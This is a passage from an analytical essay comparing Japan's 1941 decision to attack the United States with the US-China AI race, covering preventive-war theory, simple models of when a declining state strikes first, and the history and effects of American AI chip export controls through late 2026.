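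Both doubters and enthusiasts thought that yielding would end Japan's status as a great power. Hara said that giving in would throw away the gains of the wars against China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05. Tojo feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation". Togo argued during the review that things would improve if the Americans eased their terms a little and Japan accepted them. But even he read Hull's final note as a demand that Japan surrender its position in the Far East, which he considered national suicide.

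### Attacking only the British and Dutch

Japan wanted oil, rubber and tin, which it could get from the Dutch East Indies and British Malaya. The Philippines had little that it needed. *The Decision for War* suggests that attacking the United States at all was perhaps Japan's major error. If Japan had left Hawaii and the Philippines alone, Roosevelt would have had to choose between asking Congress for an unpopular war and letting Japan take the resources.

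Record writes that Japan's leaders seemed oblivious to Roosevelt's political difficulties. This slightly overstates the case, because they twice considered delaying war with America. In August the army favoured attacking Malaya first, then the Indies, and the Philippines last, to put off that war as long as possible. The objection was that the Americans would meanwhile make the Philippines impregnable and could cut Japan's new supply lines from there. The army and navy compromised on attacking Malaya and the Philippines together.

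In October the Liaison Conference asked whether Japan could fight only the Netherlands, or only the Netherlands and Britain, and concluded that this was impossible. It accepted that the United States might not enter the war at once, but expected it to do so as early as possible, partly to protect its supplies of rubber and tin and its position in the Philippines, and partly because Americans would be readier to defend the Pacific than Europe. The conference said almost nothing else about American public opinion and did not discuss Congress, though its study covered Soviet tank transfers and airfield construction.

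Roosevelt had reason to doubt that Americans would support a war to stop Japan's expansion. In a Gallup poll in February 1941, 56 percent favoured trying to stop Japan from taking Singapore and the Indies, but only 39 percent would risk war to do so. In an August poll by *Fortune* magazine, about a third wanted to defend the Philippines, the Indies and Australia, and another 22 percent wanted to defend some part of that area. The same month, the House of Representatives voted to extend the military draft by a margin of one vote. Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins remembered that the president had worried Japan would avoid American territory and was relieved, despite the losses, when Japan attacked it. Hull later said he didn't know whether America would have entered the war by then if Japan had not attacked it.

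But there is also good evidence that America would have fought over Malaya or the Indies. In November Roosevelt asked his cabinet whether the country would support such a war, and every member said yes. On 1 and 3 December he promised the British ambassador armed support. On the morning of 7 December, before the raid, the secretaries of state, war and the navy agreed that America should fight if Britain did, and Roosevelt expected to address Congress the next day. Russett concludes that the Japanese had read American intentions correctly.

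Roosevelt's intentions did not determine how Congress would vote. If Japan had spared American territory, the United States would probably have entered the war later, or with the country divided, and either would have suited Japan better than what happened. The navy had good reason to worry about its exposed flank, but its leaders never weighed that risk against the political value of making Roosevelt fire first.

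### The same expectation in Washington

Some Americans had also stopped expecting peace. Ickes, who had wanted to end oil sales, favoured a preventive war against Japan, and Roosevelt may have let the embargo stand because he too expected war. Much of the public was fatalistic about the European war. History News Network's *How FDR prepared for a war he thought might be inevitable* cites an October Gallup poll in which three quarters of respondents said that America was bound to enter that war or was already in it.

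This pessimism may have prevented a truce. In late November Hull's department drafted a three-month agreement under which Japan would leave southern Indochina and the United States would sell it some cotton, medical supplies and oil for civilian use. The American army and navy wanted the agreement because they needed time. But China protested bitterly, Churchill backed the Chinese, and Hull doubted that Japan would accept. On 26 November he and Roosevelt decided that the small chance of success did not justify the damage to Chinese morale, and Hull sent Japan his demands without the truce offer.

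Japan might well have refused the three-month truce anyway. It would have lasted until late February, and Japan's planners thought an offensive would be impossible by March. The truce would have given the Americans time to finish their preparations while using up most of the time Japan had left to attack.

### Whether the decision was rational

The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison called the decision "a strategic imbecility". Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the intelligence failure at Pearl Harbor, thought it "most unreal" to assume that a country with ten times Japan's military potential would accept the loss of its position in the Far East after a short struggle. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, argues that the decision was rational, which he defines as a conscious attempt to get the most of what one values, based on consistent values. He finds that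 Japan's leaders met this standard in a "prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives".

These judgments conflict less than they seem to. Morison was judging the strategy, while Sagan was judging how the leaders chose it. People can reason carefully from false beliefs and still reach a disastrous decision. Wohlstetter herself wrote that the desire to avoid losing status had forced Japan into war, which is close to Sagan's view.

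Nagano made the starkest case for war in September, when he said that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and so must fight. If submission is as bad as defeat, fighting is the better choice however small the chance of winning, because losing would leave Japan no worse off than submitting. This helps explain why Yamamoto's warnings, which were about the odds, changed so little. Refuting Nagano's argument required showing that submission was less bad than defeat. Togo tried to show this, and he was right. Defeat stripped Japan of all its colonies and left its cities in ruins, and the country later grew rich without an empire.

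Another explanation, from the historian Kuniaki Makino, applies a finding from psychology to 1941. People who face a certain loss often prefer a gamble that is worse on average but gives them some chance of losing nothing. For Japan's leaders, waiting meant a steady and visible decline, while war offered a small chance of keeping everything. They would also have got no credit for avoiding a war, and once the oil had gone, people would have asked why the navy had not fought when it could. If this account is right, it counts somewhat against Sagan, since a person who gambles only because a choice looks like a loss does not have the consistent values that his definition requires.

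Even on Sagan's account, Japan's leaders examined some questions much less thoroughly than others. They thought the war might end when Americans tired of it after Japanese victories in the south or a British surrender. But as Russett notes, they never analysed how a surprise attack would affect the American will to fight.

### How far the prediction fulfilled itself

For a belief that war is inevitable to lead to war, it has to be held by people who can order an attack and who think time is against them, as it was in Tokyo. Record draws a broader lesson, that a war becomes inevitable when at least one side believes it is. That can't be a general rule, since Ickes believed in fighting Japan and his government did not attack.

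Japan's war with Britain and the Netherlands followed from its decision to take their colonies' oil by force. Its war with the United States came partly from its leaders' belief that America would fight, which led them to attack first. The attack gave Roosevelt a united country and a declaration of war that he might otherwise have struggled to get. The belief also undermined diplomacy, because it made concessions look pointless and let the military set a deadline for the talks.

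But the conflict was real. Japan and the United States wanted incompatible things in China, and by December Roosevelt meant to fight if Japan attacked the British. War at some point was likely. By acting on their certainty, Japan's leaders brought it forward and removed whatever chance there was that Congress would have refused to fight. On 1 December Nagano told the Imperial Conference that Britain and the United States had obviously already decided to fight. Roosevelt promised the British ambassador armed support that same day, but he did not yet have a way to keep the promise.

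## Why a declining power may strike first, and how often one does

Nagano argued in 1941 that Japan should attack because it would only get weaker, and no American promise could have answered that argument. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a rising power cannot believably promise not to use its future strength. They have worked out when this problem should lead even a careful government to attack, but governments have faced it much more often than they have gone to war over it.

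### The promise that a rising power cannot make

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why they sometimes fail to.

One reason is private information. In 1903 the Tsar's government refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's leaders knew more about both armies than the Russians did, but they could not prove their strength without revealing how they planned to use it. They attacked in 1904. Acheson misjudged Japan's willingness to attack in much the same way in 1941.

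The other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side misjudges anything. In Fearon's model a rising state, A, makes a demand in each period, and a declining state, B, either gives way or fights. Both know that A will be stronger from the second period onwards. A will then demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over, and nothing A says beforehand can rule that out. The most A can do for B is to hand over everything in dispute for the first period. B does better to attack at once if

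δP2 − P1 > C(1 − δ)²

P1 and P2 are A's chances of winning a war in the first period and afterwards, C is B's losses from the war, and δ is the weight B gives to each period relative to the one before. Suppose that a period is a year, that B gives next year 90 percent of the weight of this one, and that B's losses from a war would equal losing everything in dispute for a year. If A's chance of winning is 50 percent now, a rise to 57 percent is enough to make B attack, because B would suffer the war's losses only once, whereas the worse bargain would be permanent.

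Fearon's declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Tojo's fear of "gradual impoverishment" was of this kind. This also makes the AI race more comparable to Pearl Harbor, since a country that expects a rival with better AI to bully it, but not invade it, may still have a reason to attack.

State B has a commitment problem too. If B could commit now to fighting next year rather than giving in, A could not use its growth to win concessions, and B would have no reason to attack now. Nuclear weapons may nearly solve this problem. Fearon argues in his later essay on AGI that a nuclear state can keep refusing demands however rich its rival becomes. If he is right, such a state loses little by letting its rival grow.

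Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same condition behind preventive war and several other kinds of conflict. Bargaining fails when power shifts more in a single period than the two sides would save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, a patient state should attack when its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If the same gain comes gradually, the rival can usually avoid war by making concessions as it grows.

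The speed of a decline therefore matters as much as its size. A settlement might have made up for the slow first stage of Japan's decline against the American fleet, but the oil cut-off then caused years' worth of decline within months. Powell also describes a separate motive. A state may attack because arming forever to deter a rival would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

Japan is an awkward case for both models. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models imply rising states will keep the peace, because they gain by waiting. Yet Monteiro and Debs count the Japan of the Second World War as a weak but rising state. Whether Japan was rising depends largely on the date. It had been gaining ground for decades, but by September 1941 its planners forecast declines in oil, ships and aircraft. A more serious problem is that Fearon and Powell treat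 the shift in power behind a preventive war as something that happens to a state, whereas Japan brought on part of its own decline by moving into southern Indochina.

### Expected trade and present trade

An embargo weakens a country for a future war and also makes peace less attractive. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* builds a theory on the second effect. Liberal scholars argue that trade discourages war because both sides would lose by fighting, while realists argue that dependence on trade can lead to war. A reviewer in a roundtable for the diplomatic history forum H-Diplo/ISSF explains that Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on what leaders expect of future trade and investment. Leaders who expect to lose raw materials and markets have more reason to start a crisis, according to the book's description on the digital lending library Hoopla.

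Japan's rush to stockpile American petrol after July 1940 shows how much present trade can differ from expected trade. Someone looking only at the customs figures would have thought the two economies were growing closer.

Gartzke, a critic of the book, doubts that Copeland's distinction adds much, because a state that holds back from war for the sake of trade is always thinking of trade it hopes to have later, whether or not the two countries are trading now. Gartzke also points out that arguments of this kind assume states want to fight and explain only what restrains them. Both objections to the theory seem fair, but neither changes the practical advice to judge an embargo by what the other side expects next year. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) returns to the subject, citing Russia's threats over Ukraine and China's over Taiwan as evidence that economic ties can do only so much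 to keep the peace.

### A small model of the 1941 decision

A few lines of arithmetic can show how these factors combine. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody in Tokyo wrote down such figures. The model scores outcomes from 0 (losing everything in dispute) to 1 (winning it all), before subtracting the cost of any war. The chance of winning here is the declining state's, unlike in Fearon's formula.

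- p1 is its chance of winning a war now.
- p2 is its chance of winning a war later.
- c is the cost of fighting, which it pays whether it wins or loses.
- s is the value of continued peace.
- q is the chance, as its leaders see it, that war will come later if they do not start one now.

Attacking now is worth p1 − c. Waiting brings peace with probability 1 − q and a war on worse terms with probability q, so the leaders should attack if

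p1 − c > (1 − q)s + q(p2 − c)

Solving for q gives the threshold, q*, above which attacking is the better choice:

q* = (s − p1 + c) / (s − p2 + c)

Take a country with a 30 percent chance of winning now and 10 percent later, a war cost of 0.3, and a peace worth 0.4. Its threshold is 0.4 divided by 0.6, or 0.67, so its leaders should attack if they think a later war is more than 67 percent likely. An attack is worth zero to them on average, so they would choose it only because waiting looked worse.

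Now suppose an embargo halves the value of peace to 0.2 and the later chance of winning to 5 percent. The threshold falls to 0.44. The table shows the two effects separately.

| Situation | Value of peace (s) | Later chance of winning (p2) | Threshold (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Embargo makes peace poorer only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Embargo worsens later odds only | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
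| Embargo does both | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.44 |

With these numbers, sanctions add to the danger mostly by making peace worse for the rival. A government that imposes them to weaken the rival's forces may be focusing on the smaller effect. Nagano's claim that submission meant ruin amounts to setting s at zero, which makes the threshold zero too. A leader who accepted that claim and these odds would attack if there were any chance of a later war.

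A higher cost of war, c, raises the threshold for leaders who are unsure whether war is coming. But if q is 1, they expect to bear c whatever they do, so it cancels out of the comparison, and they should attack if p1 is even slightly higher than p2. Raising c tenfold, to 3, lifts the first threshold only from 0.67 to 0.94. A warning that Tokyo would burn could sway a minister who thought peace might last, but it had much less force with one who was certain of war.

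The model makes at least two simplifications that matter. It assumes that a later war would be as damaging as an early one, and that leaders have only one chance to attack. Most governments can wait a month, learn more and decide again, which is a good reason to delay. In 1941, Japan's fuel stocks and campaign timetable left it little of that freedom.

The model also takes q as given. Monteiro and Debs ask what would cause the later war that a declining state expects. Japan's planners had an answer of sorts, because they meant to seize the Indies and thought the United States would fight over it. A Chinese or American government would need its own answer before certainty about a later war could make its losses from attacking irrelevant.

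### A follower that expects domination, not war

For a country that fears a rival's AI, the bad outcome is that the rival pulls ahead and dictates terms, which may happen without any fighting. Let r be the chance of this domination as the follower's leaders see it, and d the value of living under it. With probability w, a strike on the rival's compute succeeds and cuts the chance of domination from r to r'; otherwise the chance stays at r. Either way, the follower loses k by striking, including losses from the likely retaliation.

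Without a strike, the follower expects (1 − r)s + rd. A successful strike improves that by (r − r')(s − d), so the leaders should attack if

w(r − r')(s − d) > k

Suppose peace is worth 0.4 to the follower and being dominated is worth 0.1. The follower thinks it has an 80 percent chance of being dominated, believes a successful strike would halve that to 40 percent, and gives the strike an even chance of working. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.06. If an open missile attack loses the follower 0.3, the same as the war in the first model, that loss is five times the expected gain. But if the follower could do the same damage through untraceable sabotage and lose only 0.04, it would expect to come out 0.02 ahead.

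Greater certainty would not make the missile attack worthwhile. Even if the follower were sure that it would otherwise be dominated, and that a strike would work and remove the danger completely, the gain would be 0.3, which only equals k, the losses from war. Japan's leaders could ignore those losses because they expected to suffer them anyway. A follower that expects to be overtaken in peacetime suffers them only if it attacks, so k counts against attacking however pessimistic its leaders are.

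The follower could still end up in a position like Japan's in 1941 in two ways. Its leaders might think that domination would be far worse than losing whatever is now in dispute. If they put d at −1, the gain in the example rises from 0.06 to 0.28, which is almost enough to justify the missiles. Or they might expect the winner to disarm them by force. They would then expect a war even if they didn't strike, so the cost of war would drop out of the comparison, as it did for Japan.

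Between nuclear powers, k depends on the risk that the conflict escalates. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would keep r low. But they also think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think this is most likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an explosive rate, which would fit Powell's condition of a large, rapid shift in power.

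Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more worried. They argue that a state might expect to be able to attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons without the conflict escalating. They call such an attack pre-emptive, although by RAND's definitions it would be preventive. In the model, a state that believes this assigns a low value to k. That estimate may be badly wrong, and the state would find out only after attacking.

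### Governments that considered attacking

From 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its lead was bound to shrink, so it had about as clear a window of opportunity as any state has ever had. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), which a University of Maryland scholar prepared for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, reports that Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both expressed the logic of using that window against Stalin. It attributes American restraint partly to the diplomat George Kennan's judgment that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler, but more to a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

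Both explanations fit into the first model. Kennan was arguing for a lower q. The moral objection is a drawback of attacking, separate from the cost of fighting, c. It applies only to a government that strikes first, so unlike c, it does not cancel out when leaders become certain of war. Japan's leaders debated the timing and odds of their attack at length, but moral objections played little part in their reasoning.

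In 1963 and 1964 Washington considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. In July 1963 John F. Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested. The following spring, State Department planners concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers told him that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested its first bomb a month later. Fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation can't explain the decision not to attack, because China had no nuclear weapons yet. The planners had judged that the gap between s and d was small. Their calm estimate helped prevent an attack, whereas overestimating how much a rival's new weapon will matter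 can push a government towards one.

By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. China's arsenal was still tiny and certain to grow. But the Soviet Union did not attack, and in September its premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, where they agreed to hold talks. Some of the Soviet threats were probably meant to get China to negotiate, so it is hard to say how close the two countries came to a larger war.

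Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 fits the second model well. Israel's leaders thought an Iraqi bomb would threaten their country's existence, so d was very low. The reactor was one building that a few aircraft could destroy. Iraq was already at war with Iran and had no nuclear weapons, so Israel could expect little retaliation.

Israel had made the opposite choice in October 1973, when it expected an Egyptian attack and decided not to strike first. An Israeli strike would have been pre-emptive, so the case tests a different kind of reasoning, but it shows how much k can include. RAND finds that the political damage abroad outweighed even considerable military advantages. A state that depends on allies has to consider how they, as well as the enemy, will respond to a strike.

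Europe in 1914 is the closest case to Japan's. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon thinks this made them willing to risk a general war. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but no one could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. The preventive motive made a dangerous crisis worse, but even here Fearon does not think it caused the war alone, because Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

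All the preventive cases involved a commitment problem, so it can't explain why some governments attacked and others did not. The harm an attacker could expect to suffer explains more. Israel attacked Osirak when its enemy was weak and distracted, while the Soviet Union in 1969 held back from attacking a huge country with a few nuclear weapons. Still, a handful of cases that differ in so many ways cannot settle the question, and Japan attacked despite dangers that its own fleet commander had described.

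### What the choice of Pearl Harbor leaves out

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy argued that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war. Fearon cites both, and both can be right, because Taylor looked only at cases where war broke out, which doesn't show how often preventive motives lead to war.

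Suppose, for illustration, that 200 governments face a serious relative decline over a century, and ten of them start a war because of it. A historian who studies those ten wars will find a preventive motive in every one. But an official who wants to know whether a declining rival will attack needs to look at all 200 governments, of which 5 percent attacked.

Using Pearl Harbor as the model for an AI crisis is an extreme form of selection bias, because it means studying only a case that ended in attack. That case cannot be used to estimate how often the same pressures ended some other way. Relying on it also makes features of the story look more important than they may be. Japan had an embargo, a closing window for action and a belief that war was inevitable, but other states may have had all three and stayed at peace.

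Adding the American, Soviet and Israeli cases helps only a little. Governments leave records of rejecting an attack only if they seriously considered one, so the list omits every state that never did. Of the decisions about preventive attack after 1945 described here, one in four led to the proposed attack, but that figure mostly reflects which episodes historians have found interesting.

The *Historical Trends* report argues that the bias runs the other way, and that people forget preventive wars because they do not want to credit dictators with real fears or admit that democracies have planned to start wars. Its examples include British talk of "Copenhagening" rival navies, after the 1807 attack on Denmark's fleet, and Polish and French thinking about a preventive war against Hitler. These examples suggest that governments contemplate preventive war more often than scholars suppose, but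 they also add to the cases of restraint, because the governments considered attacking and did not.

Better counting may also be of limited help. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon's 1995 article, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that what finally tips a particular crisis into war is close to chance. If so, Japan's decision to attack in December 1941 was partly a matter of chance, and historians can't fully explain it. Some conditions could still make war more likely, and an embargo on a state that already expects war probably does.

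### Racing, bargaining and finding allies

A state that is falling behind usually has options other than attacking. It can try to catch up, as the Soviet Union did after 1945, look for allies, or bargain with the rising state. The rising state may have reason to agree, because giving up some of its new strength could save it from being attacked. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, and sometimes did. Japan had tried versions of all three by late 1941, and none had restored its oil. A follower in AI today can still advance by building, buying or copying, although chip controls limit these options.

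Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence promises military dominance, rivals will have reason to attack unless they fail to see its importance, don't know about the project, or think they can still win the race. A close race might therefore be safer from attack than a lopsided one, although each side would be under more pressure to hurry.

Most formal models of the AI race leave out attacks and deal with whether countries will hurry. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two countries a choice between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If either country hurries, both take a loss for the shared risk of catastrophe. A careful country's chance of beating a hasty one is x, which is less than one half. Each country will hurry whatever the other does if (0.5 − x)(A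 − B) is greater than the shared loss. With A at 10, B at 4 and x at 0.25, that figure is 1.5. If the shared loss is greater than this, both countries can settle on the careful pace, but each will still hurry if it expects the other to, so trust and verification matter more than the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds the option of a moratorium and looks for the levels of risk at which a pause would serve each state's own interests.

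Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic about a race that has already begun. A country that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous AGI will suffer any catastrophe whether or not it deploys its own. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect its decision, just as the cost of war doesn't affect the decision of leaders who are sure that war is coming. Tan even finds that a larger potential disaster widens the range of conditions in which countries deploy at an expected loss. Tan proposes making the deploying side alone liable for harm, or sharing the prize so that coming second is bearable. Sharing the prize would also raise d in the model of an attack on compute, and so weaken the motive to strike.

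A few writers do include attacks. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding AGI "wonder weapons" or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable, though large enough shared risks could make cooperation possible. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

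These models depend on payoffs that their designers chose, so they are better for showing what would have to be true for an attack than for estimating how likely one is. Together with Powell's condition, they also suggest that racing is an imperfect substitute for attacking. A follower that speeds up has less reason to strike while it thinks it can win the race. But if the race makes everyone progress faster, the loser will fall behind more suddenly, and a preventive attack is most tempting when the loss of power is sudden.

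## Chip export controls compared with the oil embargo

Japan lost most of its oil supply within weeks, whereas the United States has built up its controls on AI chips over four years and eased them several times. Chips also aren't used up the way oil is, so China keeps the ones it already owns even though it has trouble getting more.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States restricted sales of some chipmaking machines to China as early as 2019, and added AI chips in October 2022. One aim of the 2022 rules was to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" passes commercial technology to the armed forces, so CSIS thought controls aimed only at the military could not work. The rules therefore cover civilian developers too.

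The first version of the controls had large gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that officials underestimated what a company could do with large numbers of weaker chips and relied on a limit on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could easily get around. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold Chinese firms about 790,000 modified chips before Washington banned those models in 2023. A later update added 140 companies and other organizations in four Asian countries to a trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

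Washington then loosened some controls. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted firms (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the "presumption of denial" for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Its conditions cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States.

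In 2026 the direction changed again. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that a much larger change took effect on 19 November, while Trump was preparing for more talks with Xi. The new rule deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. In its press release, BIS (2026), which now calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips, presents the rule as a way to stop customers from using remote access to get round the existing controls.

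According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the official measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, less than one percent of a leading training site. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies.

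| What a Chinese company might want | American rules in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's most advanced chips | Licence needed; officials presume refusal |
| H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips | Licence needed; officials decide case by case and cap the volume |
| Advanced chips for its own sites outside China | Licence needed |
| Large amounts of rented compute in other countries | Exporter needs a licence to supply the data centre |
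| Compute in data centres inside the United States | Legal |
| Ordinary servers without AI chips | Outside the controls |

In *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out the gap in the fifth row: a Chinese company may build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### How much compute China has

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

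Other recent estimates are close to this. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. The technology writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at roughly seven. Those ratios would give China 10 to 12 percent of the two countries' combined compute. China also has only three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

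The figures for China's own production are older. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would have made about 1.9 million of China's chips in 2024 and 2025, and Nvidia would have supplied most of the rest. Huawei's output has probably grown since. CSIS did not count smuggled chips, and it expects China to hide some of its compute, perhaps in places like aluminium smelters where heavy power use attracts no attention. All of these shares could therefore be too low.

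### Point by point against 1941

Japan got roughly 70 percent of its oil from the United States. In CSIS's projection, American-designed chips made up about 60 percent of China's supply by number, and a larger share by computing power. In both cases the United States needed other countries' help to cut off alternative supplies. In 1941 it pressed the Dutch for that help. For the chip controls, it has offered exemptions to the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, if they adopt matching rules.

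The 1941 measures were much broader than the chip controls. The asset freeze cost Japan between half and three quarters of its foreign trade, while China can still import food, fuel and ordinary electronics, and sell its goods around the world. In the threshold model of the 1941 decision, an embargo pushed Japan toward war mainly by making continued peace worth less. Chip controls barely affect everyday life in China, so they work mainly through fears about the future balance of power.

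The chip controls have also come more slowly than the oil embargo did, although the November rule shows how quickly that can change. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Companies can turn a licensing rule into something close to a ban by avoiding any business that might fall under it.

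Officials can block sales that stated policy permits, as Acheson's committee did with Japan's oil ration in 1941. Case-by-case review of H200 exports gives BIS a similar power, since it can refuse every application or just not answer. Beijing would find it hard to tell whether a delay came from slow processing or a hostile decision.

China has better substitutes than Japan had. By September 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making a 7-nanometre phone processor for Huawei, well past the 14- to 16-nanometre limit the controls were meant to enforce. SMIC used older machines, printing each layer of the chip in several passes. Huawei is reportedly testing its own version of the more advanced machines that China cannot buy, and hoping to use it for volume production by 2027.

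Smuggling fills part of the gap. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 Nvidia chips on a little over 200 megawatts at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the smuggled chips could number several hundred thousand.

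The trade figures are suggestive but not conclusive. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are shipped, so even legal goods create a gap between the two when they pass through a third country. Nanos and colleagues make a stronger argument from prices. Servers going through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

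Japan had hardly anything to withhold from the United States in return, apart from silk. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping new controls on their export, then suspended them for a year in the same truce that led BIS to suspend its affiliates rule. This may be the most reassuring difference from 1941, because Beijing can retaliate and win concessions without using force.

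The two cases also differ in what the target must do to get relief. Washington made a clear demand of Japan, to leave China and Indochina, but Japan found it unacceptable. The chip rules come with no such demand. If the aim is to hold back China's AI, Beijing can't satisfy it by changing its behaviour, and Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude, as Japan's ministries did in 1941, that concessions would bring no relief. But nobody is asking them to give up territory or admit defeat, and the H200 decision suggests that the controls are negotiable in practice. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes Washington as choosing between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between. Bargaining looks less likely to lead to war, because it gives Beijing a reason to wait for the next deal.

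### A tank that empties and a share that shrinks

The most important difference is that ships burn oil, while chips can be used again. A navy that can't import oil will have to stop sailing by a date its planners can work out. If all chip exports to China ended, Chinese developers would still have all their existing compute and could keep training models with it.

China's share of total compute would shrink. Suppose China has a fixed fleet of 20 units of compute and its rival has 80, which double every year. China's share would fall from 20 percent to 11 percent after one year (20 out of 180) and 6 percent after two (20 out of 340). The table compares this with an oil stock that would last two years, and with a fleet that grows by half each year from domestic production and smuggling.

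| Case | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil left, with no imports | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of compute, fixed fleet | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| Share of compute, fleet growing by half each year | 20% | 16% | 12% |

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country that held 20 percent of the total and added no more would fall to 6 percent in one year and 2 percent in two. China has to more than triple its compute every year to keep its share.

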